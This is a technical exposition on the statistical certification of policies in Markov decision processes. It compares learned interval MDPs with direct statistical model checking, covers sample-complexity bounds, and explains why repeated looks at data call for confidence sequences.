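For one fixed policy, states that are hard to reach often matter little. If the policy enters a state in only one run out of a thousand and never comes back to it, what happens there can change the satisfaction probability by at most 0.001. But a hard-to-reach state can matter a lot if the policy retries until it gets there. Suppose a robot has to pass twenty doors in a row to reach the state s0 of the original running example. It passes each door with probability 1/2 and otherwise has to go back to the first. The robot eventually reaches s0 with probability 1, so all the states before it have the value 0.857. Small errors in the door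 probabilities don't affect this value, which depends entirely on s0. But the robot needs about 2.1 million steps on average to get there, and each arrival yields 1.43 samples. A thousand samples therefore take about 1.5 billion steps, and every additional door doubles that number.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives a bound for this kind of access. Its algorithm treats every state-action pair with fewer than K samples as if it led to certain success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps from the initial state, updates the counts and repeats. If the model overestimates a policy's value, the error must come from undersampled pairs, so running the policy is likely to produce the missing data. The algorithm stops when the policy can no longer reach an undersampled pair within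 T steps.

Here T is the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T for which a run of T steps has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of some such set at least twice. For an MDP, Perez and colleagues take the maximum over all memoryless deterministic policies. A run of this length usually shows which states will recur forever, which is what LTL requirements depend on. Some parameter of this kind is unavoidable, because the lower bound of Yang and colleagues depends on an individual transition probability as well as on the size of the MDP.

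The number of samples per pair, K, grows as |S|²T²/ε², apart from logarithms, for the same reason as in Fu and Topcu's bound. The final policy is then within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Perez and colleagues also bound the number of steps during which the current policy can be more than 9ε below the optimum, and this bound grows as

|S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴.

One factor of |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. A factor of T/ε arises because each attempt takes T steps and may have only probability ε of finding a useful pair. The remaining 1/ε comes from using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the number of successful attempts, and a tail bound for rare events would remove it.

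In Perez and colleagues' gridworld experiment, the product has twelve states and four actions, and T is 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives K = 71 million, and the program ran for about forty minutes. The theorem guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum, though every policy they observed was optimal. In a second example, a chain of eight states, they tried different values of K and found that much smaller values were usually enough. They conclude that the bounds can be tightened.

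The certifier also has to know T. If only p_min is available, Perez and colleagues offer the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|),

which is exponential in the number of states. For the gridworld, where p_min is 0.2, it gives 22 billion instead of 19. Since K grows with T², the number of samples per pair would rise from 71 million to about 10²⁶. The true T can also be exponential, as the twenty doors show.

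*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) covers the easier case, in which the learner can sample any state-action pair. The main term of its bound is roughly |S|²H⁴/ε², where H is an effective horizon. The full bound also depends on a lower limit for the non-zero transition probabilities.

Starting every run in the initial state can also save work if the current bounds guide the runs. In the experiments of Ashok and colleagues, the grey-box version found the exact answer for a model with 27,766 states after exploring 7 percent of them. The black-box version explored 4 percent and narrowed the answer to an interval of width 0.026. But on a model with 83,153 states, the black-box version did not complete its first 10,000 runs within thirty minutes.

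### How far the counts could fall

Theorists know the best possible sample counts for discounted rewards. Discounting limits the effective horizon to H = 1/(1 − γ) steps whatever the transition probabilities are, so neither T nor p_min is needed. Azar and colleagues consider a learner that can sample any of N state-action pairs and wants to estimate the optimal values to within ε. They prove that

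N · ln(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples are enough, up to a constant factor, and that no algorithm can manage with fewer in general. In the MDPs behind their lower bound, each intermediate state returns to itself with high probability, like s0 in the slow version of the running example.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a discounted total can be as large as H. Dividing by H puts it on the same scale as a satisfaction probability, and the number of samples needed per state-action pair is then H/ε², apart from constants and logarithms. Hoeffding's inequality alone leads to H²/ε², and the improvement comes from taking the variance into account. In the slow example, the outcome of a run is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.09. This variance accumulates over an average of fifty steps, or 0.0018 per step, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for 0.25 per step. Azar and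 colleagues show that the variance of the discounted total satisfies its own Bellman equation, and they combine this with Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the variance.

Intervals give a looser certificate when a state-action pair has many possible next states. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 equally likely states, half of them harmless and half fatal. 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the total probability of the fatal half to within 0.014 at 95 percent confidence. But the Hoeffding interval for each single state runs from 0 to about 0.024, so nature can again push all the individual errors in the same direction. It can move all the probability to the fatal half, which makes the certified probability of survival 0, even though the true value depends only on the fatal half's total.

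The table shows how the number of samples per state-action pair depends on the number m of next states, the horizon H, and the permitted error ε in a value that lies between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and the second row holds only for small ε.

| Method | Samples per pair |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | m²H²/ε² |
| Intervals that adapt to the variance | mH/ε² |
| L1 balls with Hoeffding's inequality | mH²/ε² |
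| Best possible for the optimal discounted value | H/ε² |

With m = |S| and H = T, the first row is the count that Perez and colleagues obtain.

The last row applies to policies as well as values. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, analyse the simplest method, which estimates each probability by its observed frequency and computes the best policy for the resulting model. They prove that this policy is within ε of the optimum after about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples in total. In a large model, this can be fewer than the |S|²|A| transition probabilities, so the learner can find a good policy without accurate estimates of the individual probabilities.

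The proof is difficult because the policy and the estimated values depend on the same samples. The usual remedy is to show that the estimated model is accurate for all policies at once, and a simple version of that argument requires a number of samples proportional to |S|². Agarwal and colleagues instead modify the model by making one state absorbing, so that the values no longer depend on the samples taken in that state. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has since settled the best possible rates for discounted and average rewards up to absolute constants, though it calls the setting "highly idealized".

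These rates apply to finding the optimal value, or a nearly optimal policy, for one reward function, whereas the intervals support a certificate for every policy and every requirement, so the rates do not show that interval MDPs are simply inefficient. The comparison also depends on constants. For 100 states, four actions, H = 50 and an error of 1 percent of the largest possible value, the theorem of Azar and colleagues, with their published constants, requires 390 million samples per pair, while Hoeffding intervals with three next states require 135 million. The theorem requires fewer samples only when H exceeds about 145. Plain intervals are therefore competitive for sparse models with short horizons, but less so when actions have many possible outcomes or runs are long.

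### Interval width and model size in experiments

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, measured how certification fares as interval MDPs grow. Their method recommends a set of actions in each state, and a person may pick any of them at every step. For each model within the intervals, the loss is the gap between the best expected discounted reward and the reward from the least favourable picks. They certify that this loss stays below a given limit in every model and from every starting state, rather than certifying a satisfaction probability. The rewards also have intervals, and Song and Marrero specify all the intervals directly instead of learning them from samples.

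This standard is demanding because the benchmark changes with the model, so a policy can have a good worst case and still fall far short of the optimum in some favourable model. It is also harder to check, since finding a model that violates the limit is NP-hard even for a single policy, whereas robust value iteration can check a fixed threshold efficiently.

The experiment used 432 random models with 1 to 128 states and two or four actions per state, a discount factor of 0.9 and a loss limit of 0.5. The interval half-widths for rewards and for transition probabilities were each 0, 0.05 or 0.25. The method certified all 48 models that had no uncertainty, and 39 of the other 384. A direct analysis found a policy within the limit for 18 more, all with a single state. The table counts these 18 together with the models the method certified.

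| States | Suitable policy found | Proved impossible | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 1 | 29 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 33 | 15 |
| 16, 32, 64 and 128 (each) | 0 | 42 | 6 |

The method certified no model with uncertain transitions and eight or more states. In most cases a better algorithm could not have helped, because Song and Marrero proved that for 244 of the models, no deterministic memoryless policy stays within the limit for all transition probabilities in the intervals. These 244 include every model with uncertain transitions and 32 or more states.

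How the models were generated explains much of this. Every action can lead to every state, so with 128 states the average transition probability is 0.008. A half-width of 0.05 gives such a transition an interval from 0 to 0.058, so nature can concentrate the whole distribution on about 18 of the 128 states. Obtaining these intervals from Hoeffding's inequality would have taken 1.5 million samples for the models with four actions. The result is therefore a warning about using a fixed width in models with many next states per action. In a sparse model with 128 states and three next states per action, nature could change the distribution much less at the same width.

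Reward errors accumulate over time as transition errors do. If all rewards can shift together by up to 0.05 in either direction, the values can shift by up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The optimal value then has a range of 1, twice the loss limit, even with exact transition probabilities. Such a shift changes every policy's value equally and causes no actual loss, but a method that bounds the optimal value and the policy's value separately cannot cancel it.

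Song and Marrero also tested a simulator of sepsis treatment with 144 states and eight actions. It had ten versions, for patients with different diabetes and glucose status, and they made the intervals just wide enough to contain all ten. Their method bounds the optimal value and the policy's value separately, and it could not certify any loss limit below 26.41, even though one policy lost less than 4.45 in each of the ten versions. Because the intervals let transition probabilities vary independently for each state-action pair, the certificate also has to cover models that mix different kinds of patient.

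## When is it cheaper to test the policy directly?

If the policy is already fixed and every run settles the requirement within a bounded number of steps, nobody has to learn a model. The engineer can run the policy k times and count the successes, which researchers call statistical model checking. Each run succeeds independently with the same unknown satisfaction probability, so the count behaves like a transition count and the same intervals apply. With Hoeffding's inequality, a half-width of ε takes

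k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 18,445 runs, or at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson intervals, whatever the number of states. A certificate needs only the lower bound, and spending all of δ on that side lowers the Hoeffding count to 14,979.

In an MDP with 10,000 states and three next states per state-action pair, the 18,445 runs of 100 steps each take 1.8 million steps. Learning Hoeffding intervals of half-width 0.01 takes 700 million samples, even if they cover only the transitions that one deterministic policy uses. Over 100 steps, errors of that size can still add up to an error of as much as 1 in the satisfaction probability.

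Direct testing has a smaller advantage in tiny models. In the running example, the robot left s0 in 700 of the 1,000 trials, so the trials amount to 700 complete runs with 600 successes. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that count is 0.829 to 0.882, while the interval MDP gave 0.818 to 0.890 from the same trials. In the slow version, where the robot returns to s0 with probability 0.98 and the true value is 0.9, 120 runs with 108 successes certify a value of 0.83. Those runs take about 6,000 steps, compared with 13,000 samples for the interval MDP. The errors of the individual steps partly cancel in a direct count, whereas the interval MDP allows them all to go in the harmful direction.

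Direct testing also requires fewer assumptions. The runs only need to be independent and take place under deployment conditions. Even if the robot's chance of slipping depends on a battery level that the state omits, the share of successful runs is still a valid estimate, as long as battery levels vary in the tests as they will in use.

### Sound bounds for probabilities and rewards

Many programs for direct testing return intervals that miss the true value too often. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools and found that only two use a proven method by default when the user specifies a precision instead of a number of runs. Both use the Hoeffding count. Most of the others stop once an interval looks narrow enough, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Budde and colleagues' own tool, modes, now computes the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval.

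Designers who only want to know whether the satisfaction probability exceeds a threshold can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After every run, the test computes the ratio of the results' likelihood under a value just above the threshold to their likelihood under a value just below it, and it stops when this ratio is high or low enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the margin is 0.01 on either side and both error rates are 5 percent. For the robot, whose true value is 0.857, the test needs a little over 400 runs on average. If the true value lies within the margin, the test can give either answer.

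Expected rewards are harder to bound, because an outcome missing from the sampled runs may have a reward large enough to dominate the mean. A valid interval therefore needs a limit on the total reward of a run. If a run has at most c steps and each state gives a reward of at most r, the limit is (c + 1)r. Budde and colleagues recommend combining this limit with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW). With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the k runs with a reward of at most x differs from the true probability by at most ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)), simultaneously for all x. To get a lower bound on the mean, the program lowers the rewards of the highest-reward fraction ε of runs to the lowest possible value. For an upper bound, it raises the rewards of the lowest-reward fraction ε to the limit.

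Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 100 and each of 1,000 runs earns 10. At δ = 0.05 the fraction is 4.3 percent. Hoeffding's interval for the mean is 5.7 to 14.3, and DKW's is 9.6 to 13.9. The DKW interval always lies within Hoeffding's and is at best half as wide, as in this example.

Budde and colleagues tested the methods on 44 combinations of benchmark models and reward properties. With 1,000 runs, the textbook normal interval's coverage was significantly below the nominal 95 percent on 10 of the 44. Stopping as soon as the interval looked narrow enough gave significantly low coverage on 16, in one case only 72 percent. The coverage of the Hoeffding and DKW intervals never fell short. With 500,000 runs, the DKW intervals were on average 1.72 times narrower than Hoeffding's. Asking for a fixed precision was often impractical, since the number of runs required by Hoeffding's inequality took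 longer than the ten-minute limit 39 times.

If a run collects rewards until it reaches a target, with no step limit, its total can be arbitrarily large. Budde and colleagues prove that a two-sided guarantee on the mean is still possible given p_min and bounds on the number of states and the rewards. But for a chain with five states, p_min = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, limiting the neglected part of the mean to 1 requires allowing for runs of more than 500 million steps. Their practical method counts the highest rewards as 0 and reports only a lower bound. The gap between this bound and the true mean shrank by an average factor of 2.6 for each tenfold increase in runs. A lower bound can certify that the mean reward is high enough, but it doesn't help when the total has to stay low.

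Because DKW covers the whole distribution, it also works for requirements about bad outcomes. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound quantiles and the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of runs.

### Choosing among tested policies

An engineer who tests many policies and keeps the one with the best result faces the selection problem again. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that with uncorrected tests the highest estimate tends to 1 as the number of policies grows, regardless of the true values. For all M estimates to lie within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, each policy needs

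k = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M))) / (2ε²)

runs. The table uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Policies | Runs per policy | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
| 10 | 29,843 | 298,430 |
| 1,000 | 52,856 | 53 million |
| 1,000,000 | 87,395 | 87 billion |

The correction itself adds little work, but every policy needs its own runs. With 100 states and four actions there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic memoryless policies, so the engineer can test only a tiny fraction of them.

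Legay and colleagues draw policies at random without storing them. Each policy is represented by an integer, and a hash of that integer and the history so far determines the next action. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes an improved search that drops poor candidates early and gives their runs to better ones. For a test that needs 18,445 runs per policy, the paper's formula gives a more than thousandfold reduction in runs. The researchers used the improved search to estimate the lowest probability that six tourists meet within a time limit, in a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states. The estimates for two time limits were 0.496 and 0.745, against true values of 0.5 and 0.75, and took a few tens of minutes on a laptop. The confidence still applies only to the estimates, and a random search will probably miss all the good policies if they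 are extremely rare.

A simpler remedy is to choose the policy by any method and then test it on fresh runs. This takes 18,445 runs and needs no correction for the number of candidates the engineer considered. But if the policy fails, an engineer who revises and retests it must divide δ among the tests. An interval MDP does not require this, because its guarantee already covers every policy.

Several policies can also share data without a full interval model. Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, evaluate K given policies over a fixed number of steps by sampling from a mixture of policies. At each step, the cost depends on the largest value, over the K policies, of

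Σ d(s, a)² / μ(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the probability that the policy visits the pair at that step and μ(s, a) is the probability that the sampling distribution does. If all K policies behave alike, μ can equal d and the sum is 1. If no two of them share a pair, the best μ gives K. Apart from lower-order terms, the cost therefore lies between that of one policy and that of K separate evaluations. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) likewise finds that the hardest combination of policy and reward governs the cost, not the sum over all combinations.

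The engineer can also use one policy's runs to check several requirements, if they list the requirements beforehand and divide δ among them. With an interval MDP, they don't have to list the requirements in advance.

### When runs never end

For a reach requirement without a time limit, the engineer can stop each run after a fixed number of steps and count unfinished runs as failures, which still gives a valid lower bound. This does not work for "never enter the hazard" or "return to the charger infinitely often", because a finite run may never show success. The program has to recognise that a run has entered a set of states it can never leave. Budde and colleagues explain that this requires structural knowledge such as p_min, uses part of the confidence budget, and takes memory to store the visited states. They instead assume that each such set is a single state, as in most benchmark models.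 An interval MDP with known support does not need this assumption.

### Data from another policy

Sometimes nobody is willing to run the policy. The robot fails in one run out of seven, so 18,445 tests would cause about 2,600 collisions. Chen and colleagues mention medical treatment, where trying an untrustworthy policy could harm patients. Collecting new samples for an interval MDP can be just as dangerous, but the certifier may be able to use logs from a safer policy.

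Logs can also be used to estimate the tested policy's performance directly. Importance sampling weights each logged run by how much likelier its actions are under the tested policy than under the one that produced them. The variance of this estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose every run passes twenty junctions, the logged policy turns left or right at random, and the tested policy always turns left. Only about one logged run in a million matches the tested policy throughout, but about half of the visits to each junction are still useful samples for the interval MDP.

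An interval MDP cannot make up for data missing from the logs. If a state-action pair has no samples, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) assigns the interval [0, 1] to every possible next state. When the possible next states are known, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) assigns each of them [μ, 1], where μ is a small positive number. Either way, if the policy starts with such an action and it could lead to a hazard, the certificate is zero or close to it. If the policy reaches the pair in at most 2 percent of runs under every model within the intervals, the missing data lower the certificate by at most 0.02.

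Showing that a policy is nearly optimal requires data with wider coverage than bounding the policy's value does. If the data contain 10,000 samples of one action and none of another, the certifier can bound the first action's value precisely but can't rule out that the second always succeeds. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes finding a nearly optimal policy from verifying that it is nearly optimal, since an algorithm may find one from logs whose coverage is too limited to verify it.

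### Improvement is a different guarantee

Much work on fixed data sets promises improvement over the policy that gathered the data. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, define the goal of safe policy improvement as

value of the new policy ≥ value of the old policy − ζ,

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ is a permitted loss. This sets no absolute standard. If the old policy reaches its goal in 60 percent of runs, a new one that does so in 61 percent counts as an improvement, even if the designers require 90 percent.

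Conversely, a certifier can sometimes prove an improvement even when the certificate is poor. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the old policy earns −10 or +10, depending on an unknown probability, and the new policy earns 1 more in both cases. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the old one's best case is +10, so comparing separate bounds doesn't prove an improvement. Comparing both policies within each model shows a gain of 1, but this joint comparison is NP-hard in general.

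Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a widely used method that copies the old policy wherever data are scarce. It departs from the old policy only for state-action pairs with more than a threshold number N of samples. Wienhöft and colleagues give the standard threshold as

N = 32V² · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²),

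where V bounds the discounted values. With 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 100 million samples per pair. Their own analysis, which splits each action into steps with two outcomes, replaces the linear growth in the number of states with logarithmic growth. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, note that practitioners nevertheless set N by hand.

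Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), for example, use thresholds of 3 and 7 in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.95, the formula then permits a loss larger than the whole range of possible values. They stress that improvement alone gives no lower bound on safety, and add one with an interval MDP. Given the possible transitions, they compute the best worst-case reach-avoid probability after each action, and a shield removes actions for which it is too low. They repeated their experiments 1,000 times on each of four benchmarks. On the largest, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst results with the shield was better than the average of all results without it.

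The shield still does not certify the finished policy, because it evaluates each action assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Suppose one action leads straight to the goal, while another enters a hazard with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. With a permitted risk of 0.2, the shield allows both, since the robot could take the risky action once and then the safe one. But a policy that always takes the risky action eventually enters the hazard with probability 1. The certifier can detect this by running robust value iteration for the finished policy on the same interval MDP, which requires no new data.

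### The two methods compared

| | Direct testing | Learned interval MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Independent runs under deployment conditions, each settling the requirement in bounded time | Fixed transition probabilities on the stated states; known support or p_min for many requirements without a time limit |
| Data | New runs of the policy itself | Samples from any policy, if they cover the pairs that the certified policy uses |
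| Cost | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs per policy for any number of states, plus a logarithmic correction for several policies | Enough samples of every relevant pair, so the total grows with the model and the length of the runs |
| Output | Bounds for the policies and requirements chosen before the test | Bounds for every policy and requirement at once, often wider for any single one |

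## Can sampling continue until the bounds are tight enough?

After 1,000 samples, the Hoeffding intervals for the robot gave a certified satisfaction probability of 0.787. If the designers require 0.8, they could take more samples, recompute the intervals, and repeat until the certificate reaches 0.8. Most programs that learn interval MDPs online work in such rounds. But the intervals described so far are valid at a sample size fixed in advance, and here when sampling ends depends on the data.

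### Why repeated looks weaken the guarantee

A 95 percent interval computed after 1,000 samples misses the true probability in at most 5 percent of data sets, and so does one computed after 2,000. The two intervals can miss on different data sets, so the chance that at least one misses can exceed 5 percent. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates this effect for trials in which doctors repeatedly test whether two equally good treatments differ. A test at the 5 percent level checks whether a 95 percent interval for the difference contains zero, so the figures also apply to intervals.

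| Equally spaced looks | Chance that at least one interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* calls this practice optional stopping and contrasts it with trials that plan several analyses and use a stricter significance level for each. With ten analyses, Pocock's significance level for each is about 1 percent.

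In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) explain that the difference is whether "for all t" comes before the probability statement or inside it. A fixed-sample method ensures that, for all t, the interval after t samples is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. To stop at any time, the certifier needs a probability of at least 1 − δ that the intervals for all t are correct together. A guarantee that holds under every stopping rule requires this stronger property, because one possible rule is to stop at the first incorrect interval.

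The last row of the table follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The typical error of an observed frequency shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the width of a fixed-sample interval. Measured in standard deviations of the observed frequency, the interval's width therefore stays bounded, while the error reaches about √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often. This grows extremely slowly but eventually exceeds any bound, so someone who samples forever will get an interval that misses the true probability. Kueffner and colleagues prove this for every fixed-sample interval that contains the observed frequency and whose maximum width shrinks like 1/√n, including the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

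### A stopping rule that is always wrong

Kueffner and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with four states. The only action in s1 leads to s2 with probability p and to a losing state otherwise. The only action in s2 leads to the target with certainty, so the satisfaction probability is p. The algorithm is not given either probability, so it computes an interval for each and multiplies the two intervals.

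Suppose p is 0.5, the user wants an interval narrower than 0.5, and the algorithm resets every run on reaching s2. The algorithm then never samples the second step, so its interval for that step stays at [0, 1] and the interval for the product is [0, U], where U is the upper bound for the first step. The algorithm stops when U falls below 0.5, which is also when the interval stops containing the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this happens with probability 1, so the final interval is always wrong, even though each interval would have been valid at a preset sample size.

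The example is contrived, because the permitted width has to equal the unknown probability and the algorithm has to neglect one of the two actions. If the support is known, a graph analysis also shows that the second step is certain, so the example then needs a probability slightly below 1 there. It still refutes the general argument that, because the interval in each round is correct with probability 1 − δ, the final interval must be too.

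For p = 0.5, the fluctuations described by the law reach the edge of a Hoeffding interval at about n = e^(2/δ), which is 2 × 10¹⁷ samples for δ = 0.05. Misses can come much earlier, but Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so a nominal 95 percent interval misses in only about 0.7 percent of data sets at p = 0.5. By Pocock's calculations, about twenty equally spaced looks, each with that miss rate, keep the total error within 5 percent.

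This fits with Kueffner and colleagues finding no case in which the existing Hoeffding-based programs fail reliably. Clopper-Pearson intervals have much less slack, and Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 article by Frey showing that sampling until such an interval is narrow enough gives too little coverage for certain parameters. Correcting for repeated looks at the data is therefore more important when a tighter interval replaces Hoeffding's inequality.

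### Which earlier guarantees are affected

Kueffner and colleagues name six papers that reuse the whole confidence budget in every round, including *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and the work of Perez and colleagues on LTL. They conclude that the correctness proofs in these papers are invalid as written. The reported bounds could still be correct, and a different proof might justify some of the methods.

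They found one earlier method, by Ashok and colleagues, that handles the problem correctly in theory. It gives the first round an error budget of δ/2, the next δ/4, and so on, so that the budgets add up to δ. But the original program had a bug and did not divide δ properly, so the interval widths published in 2019 may be narrower than a correct program would have produced.

A single analysis at a preset sample size remains valid. The engineer can use a pilot study to choose that size, as long as the certificate is computed only from fresh data. In an MDP, the sample size has to be preset for each state-action pair. Fixing the number of runs is not quite enough, because how often a run visits a pair can depend on the outcomes there. For example, a run in which the robot keeps returning to s0 supplies more samples of s0. The certifier can avoid this problem by using only the first n samples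 of each pair and assigning the interval [0, 1] to every transition of a pair with fewer than n samples.

### Spending the budget over time

The simplest fix is to extend the union bound to cover every check. Before sampling, the certifier chooses the sample counts n₁, n₂, n₃, … at which it will compute an interval, and gives check i a share wᵢ of the allowed error probability δ, where the shares add up to at most 1. The interval at check i misses the true value with probability at most wᵢδ, so the probability that any of them ever misses is at most δ. Between checks, the certifier can use the intersection of all intervals so far.

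The shares and the spacing of the checks determine how fast the intervals shrink. The table gives the rates, without constants, that Kueffner and colleagues derive for shares that fall polynomially (like 1/i²) or exponentially (like 1/2ⁱ).

| Sample count at check i | Width with shares like 1/i² | Width with shares like 1/2ⁱ |
|---|---|---|
| b · i | √(log n / n) | Does not go to 0 |
| b · i² | √(log n / n) | n^(−1/4) |
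| b · 2ⁱ | √(log log n / n) | √(log n / n) |

The failure in the first row is easy to derive. With checks every b samples and a budget that halves each time, the Hoeffding half-width at check i is

√((ln(2/δ) + i · ln 2) / (2bi)).

The numerator grows as fast as the denominator, so the half-width approaches √(ln 2 / (2b)) instead of 0. This affects the method of Ashok and colleagues as described for their experiments, which use 10,000 runs in every round. A pair that comes up once in a hundred runs gains b = 100 samples per round, and if the error budget halves each round, the pair's half-width can never fall below 0.059. Their convergence theorem uses a different schedule of rounds, which avoids the problem.

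Doubling the sample count between checks gives the best rate in the table, but the gaps between checks keep growing. An engineer who just misses the required precision at one million samples has to wait until two million. Checking after every sample removes the gaps but widens the intervals more. For the robot at 1,000 samples, giving the nth check a share of the error probability proportional to 1/n² widens the Hoeffding half-width from 0.049 to 0.098 and lowers the certificate from 0.787 to 0.718.

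The union bound is much more conservative than it needs to be. It adds up the error probabilities of all checks as if errors seldom occurred together, but the data after 1,001 samples are almost the same as after 1,000, so errors at successive checks usually occur together.

### Confidence sequences from a fair bet

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per sample, such that with probability at least 1 − δ they all contain the true value. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. Dividing δ among the intervals, for example with the nth share proportional to 1/n², produces one. Better constructions treat a miss anywhere in the infinite sequence as a single event and bound its probability with Ville's inequality.

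A gambler starts with one dollar, never goes into debt and makes only fair bets, so the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. This holds because a gambler who stops on reaching 1/δ dollars still has an expected final wealth of at most one dollar, so the probability of finishing with 1/δ dollars can't exceed δ. For δ = 0.05, the probability of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 5%.

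To test whether a transition has probability q, the certifier sets up bets that are fair if q is correct. Before each sample, the certifier predicts the probability of the transition from the earlier samples. After the sample, the wealth is multiplied by

(predicted probability of what happened) / (its probability under q).

If q is the true value, the average multiplier is 1. For example, with q = 0.5 and a prediction of 0.6, the multiplier is 1.2 if the transition occurs and 0.8 if it does not. If q is wrong and the predictions improve, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. The certifier discards q when the wealth exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval. The certifier discards the true value with probability at most δ over the entire stream, so the engineer can check the interval after every sample and stop at any time.

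One simple choice is to predict (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k occurrences in n samples, which corresponds to a uniform starting guess about the probability. The product of all the multipliers then simplifies to

1 / ((n + 1) · Pr(exactly k occurrences in n samples, if the probability is q)).

The interval therefore contains every q under which the observed count has probability at least δ/(n + 1). If a coin lands heads eight times in a row, the wealth for q = 0.5 is 2⁸/9, or about 28. This exceeds 1/δ = 20 at δ = 0.05, so the certifier rejects a fair coin. After seven heads the wealth was 16, which was too low to reject it. Kueffner and colleagues show that the values of q that are not rejected always form an interval, and that a program can find its ends by bisection. The uniform guess affects the interval's width but not its coverage.

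In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) combine a union bound over exponentially growing periods with a Ville-type inequality inside each period. This "stitching" gives widths of order √(log log n / n), the best possible rate by the law of the iterated logarithm. They report that one of their numerical bounds is at most twice as wide as a fixed-sample normal interval as the sample size grows over five orders of magnitude.

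Someone with a firm limit on the number of samples may not need intervals that stay valid forever. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct narrower intervals that hold from a starting sample size m up to a chosen multiple of m. Their guarantee is asymptotic, becoming exact only as m grows, so it doesn't provide the finite-sample coverage that a certificate needs.

Starting again with fresh data still counts as a separate attempt, and all attempts have to share δ.

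### The value test

Testing each transition separately means dividing the allowed error probability among the successors, and it allows every estimate to be wrong in the harmful direction at once. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this by testing whole distributions over next states. After each sample, the certifier multiplies the wealth for each candidate distribution Q by the predicted probability of the observed next state divided by its probability under Q. It keeps every Q whose wealth has not exceeded 1/δ.

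For more than two successors, this region has no simple description in terms of separate intervals, but the program never needs one. Robust value iteration only needs the lowest value of

Σ Q(s′) · V(s′)

over the region. This is a lower bound on the Bellman update, and the method, called the value test, computes it directly. If every successor has appeared in the data and their values differ, the worst distribution has the form

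Q(s′) proportional to count(s′) / (η + V(s′)).

A smaller η shifts more probability towards next states with low values. The program adjusts only η, by bisection, until the wealth for Q equals 1/δ, so extra successors hardly complicate the search. Nature can also assign probability to a successor in the known support that hasn't appeared yet. The guarantee covers all value functions V at once, so V can change during the iteration without weakening the guarantee.

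The table compares certificates for the robot after 1,000 samples with δ = 0.05, using the same counts as before and a uniform starting guess for both tests.

| Method | Valid at | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | A preset sample size | 0.787 |
| Clopper-Pearson | A preset sample size | 0.818 |
| Hoeffding, shares like 1/i² | 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and so on | 0.766 |
| Hoeffding, shares like 1/n² | Every sample size | 0.718 |
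| Stitched bound of Howard and colleagues | Every sample size | 0.758 |
| Likelihood-ratio test for each transition | Every sample size | 0.792 |
| Value test | Every sample size | 0.794 |

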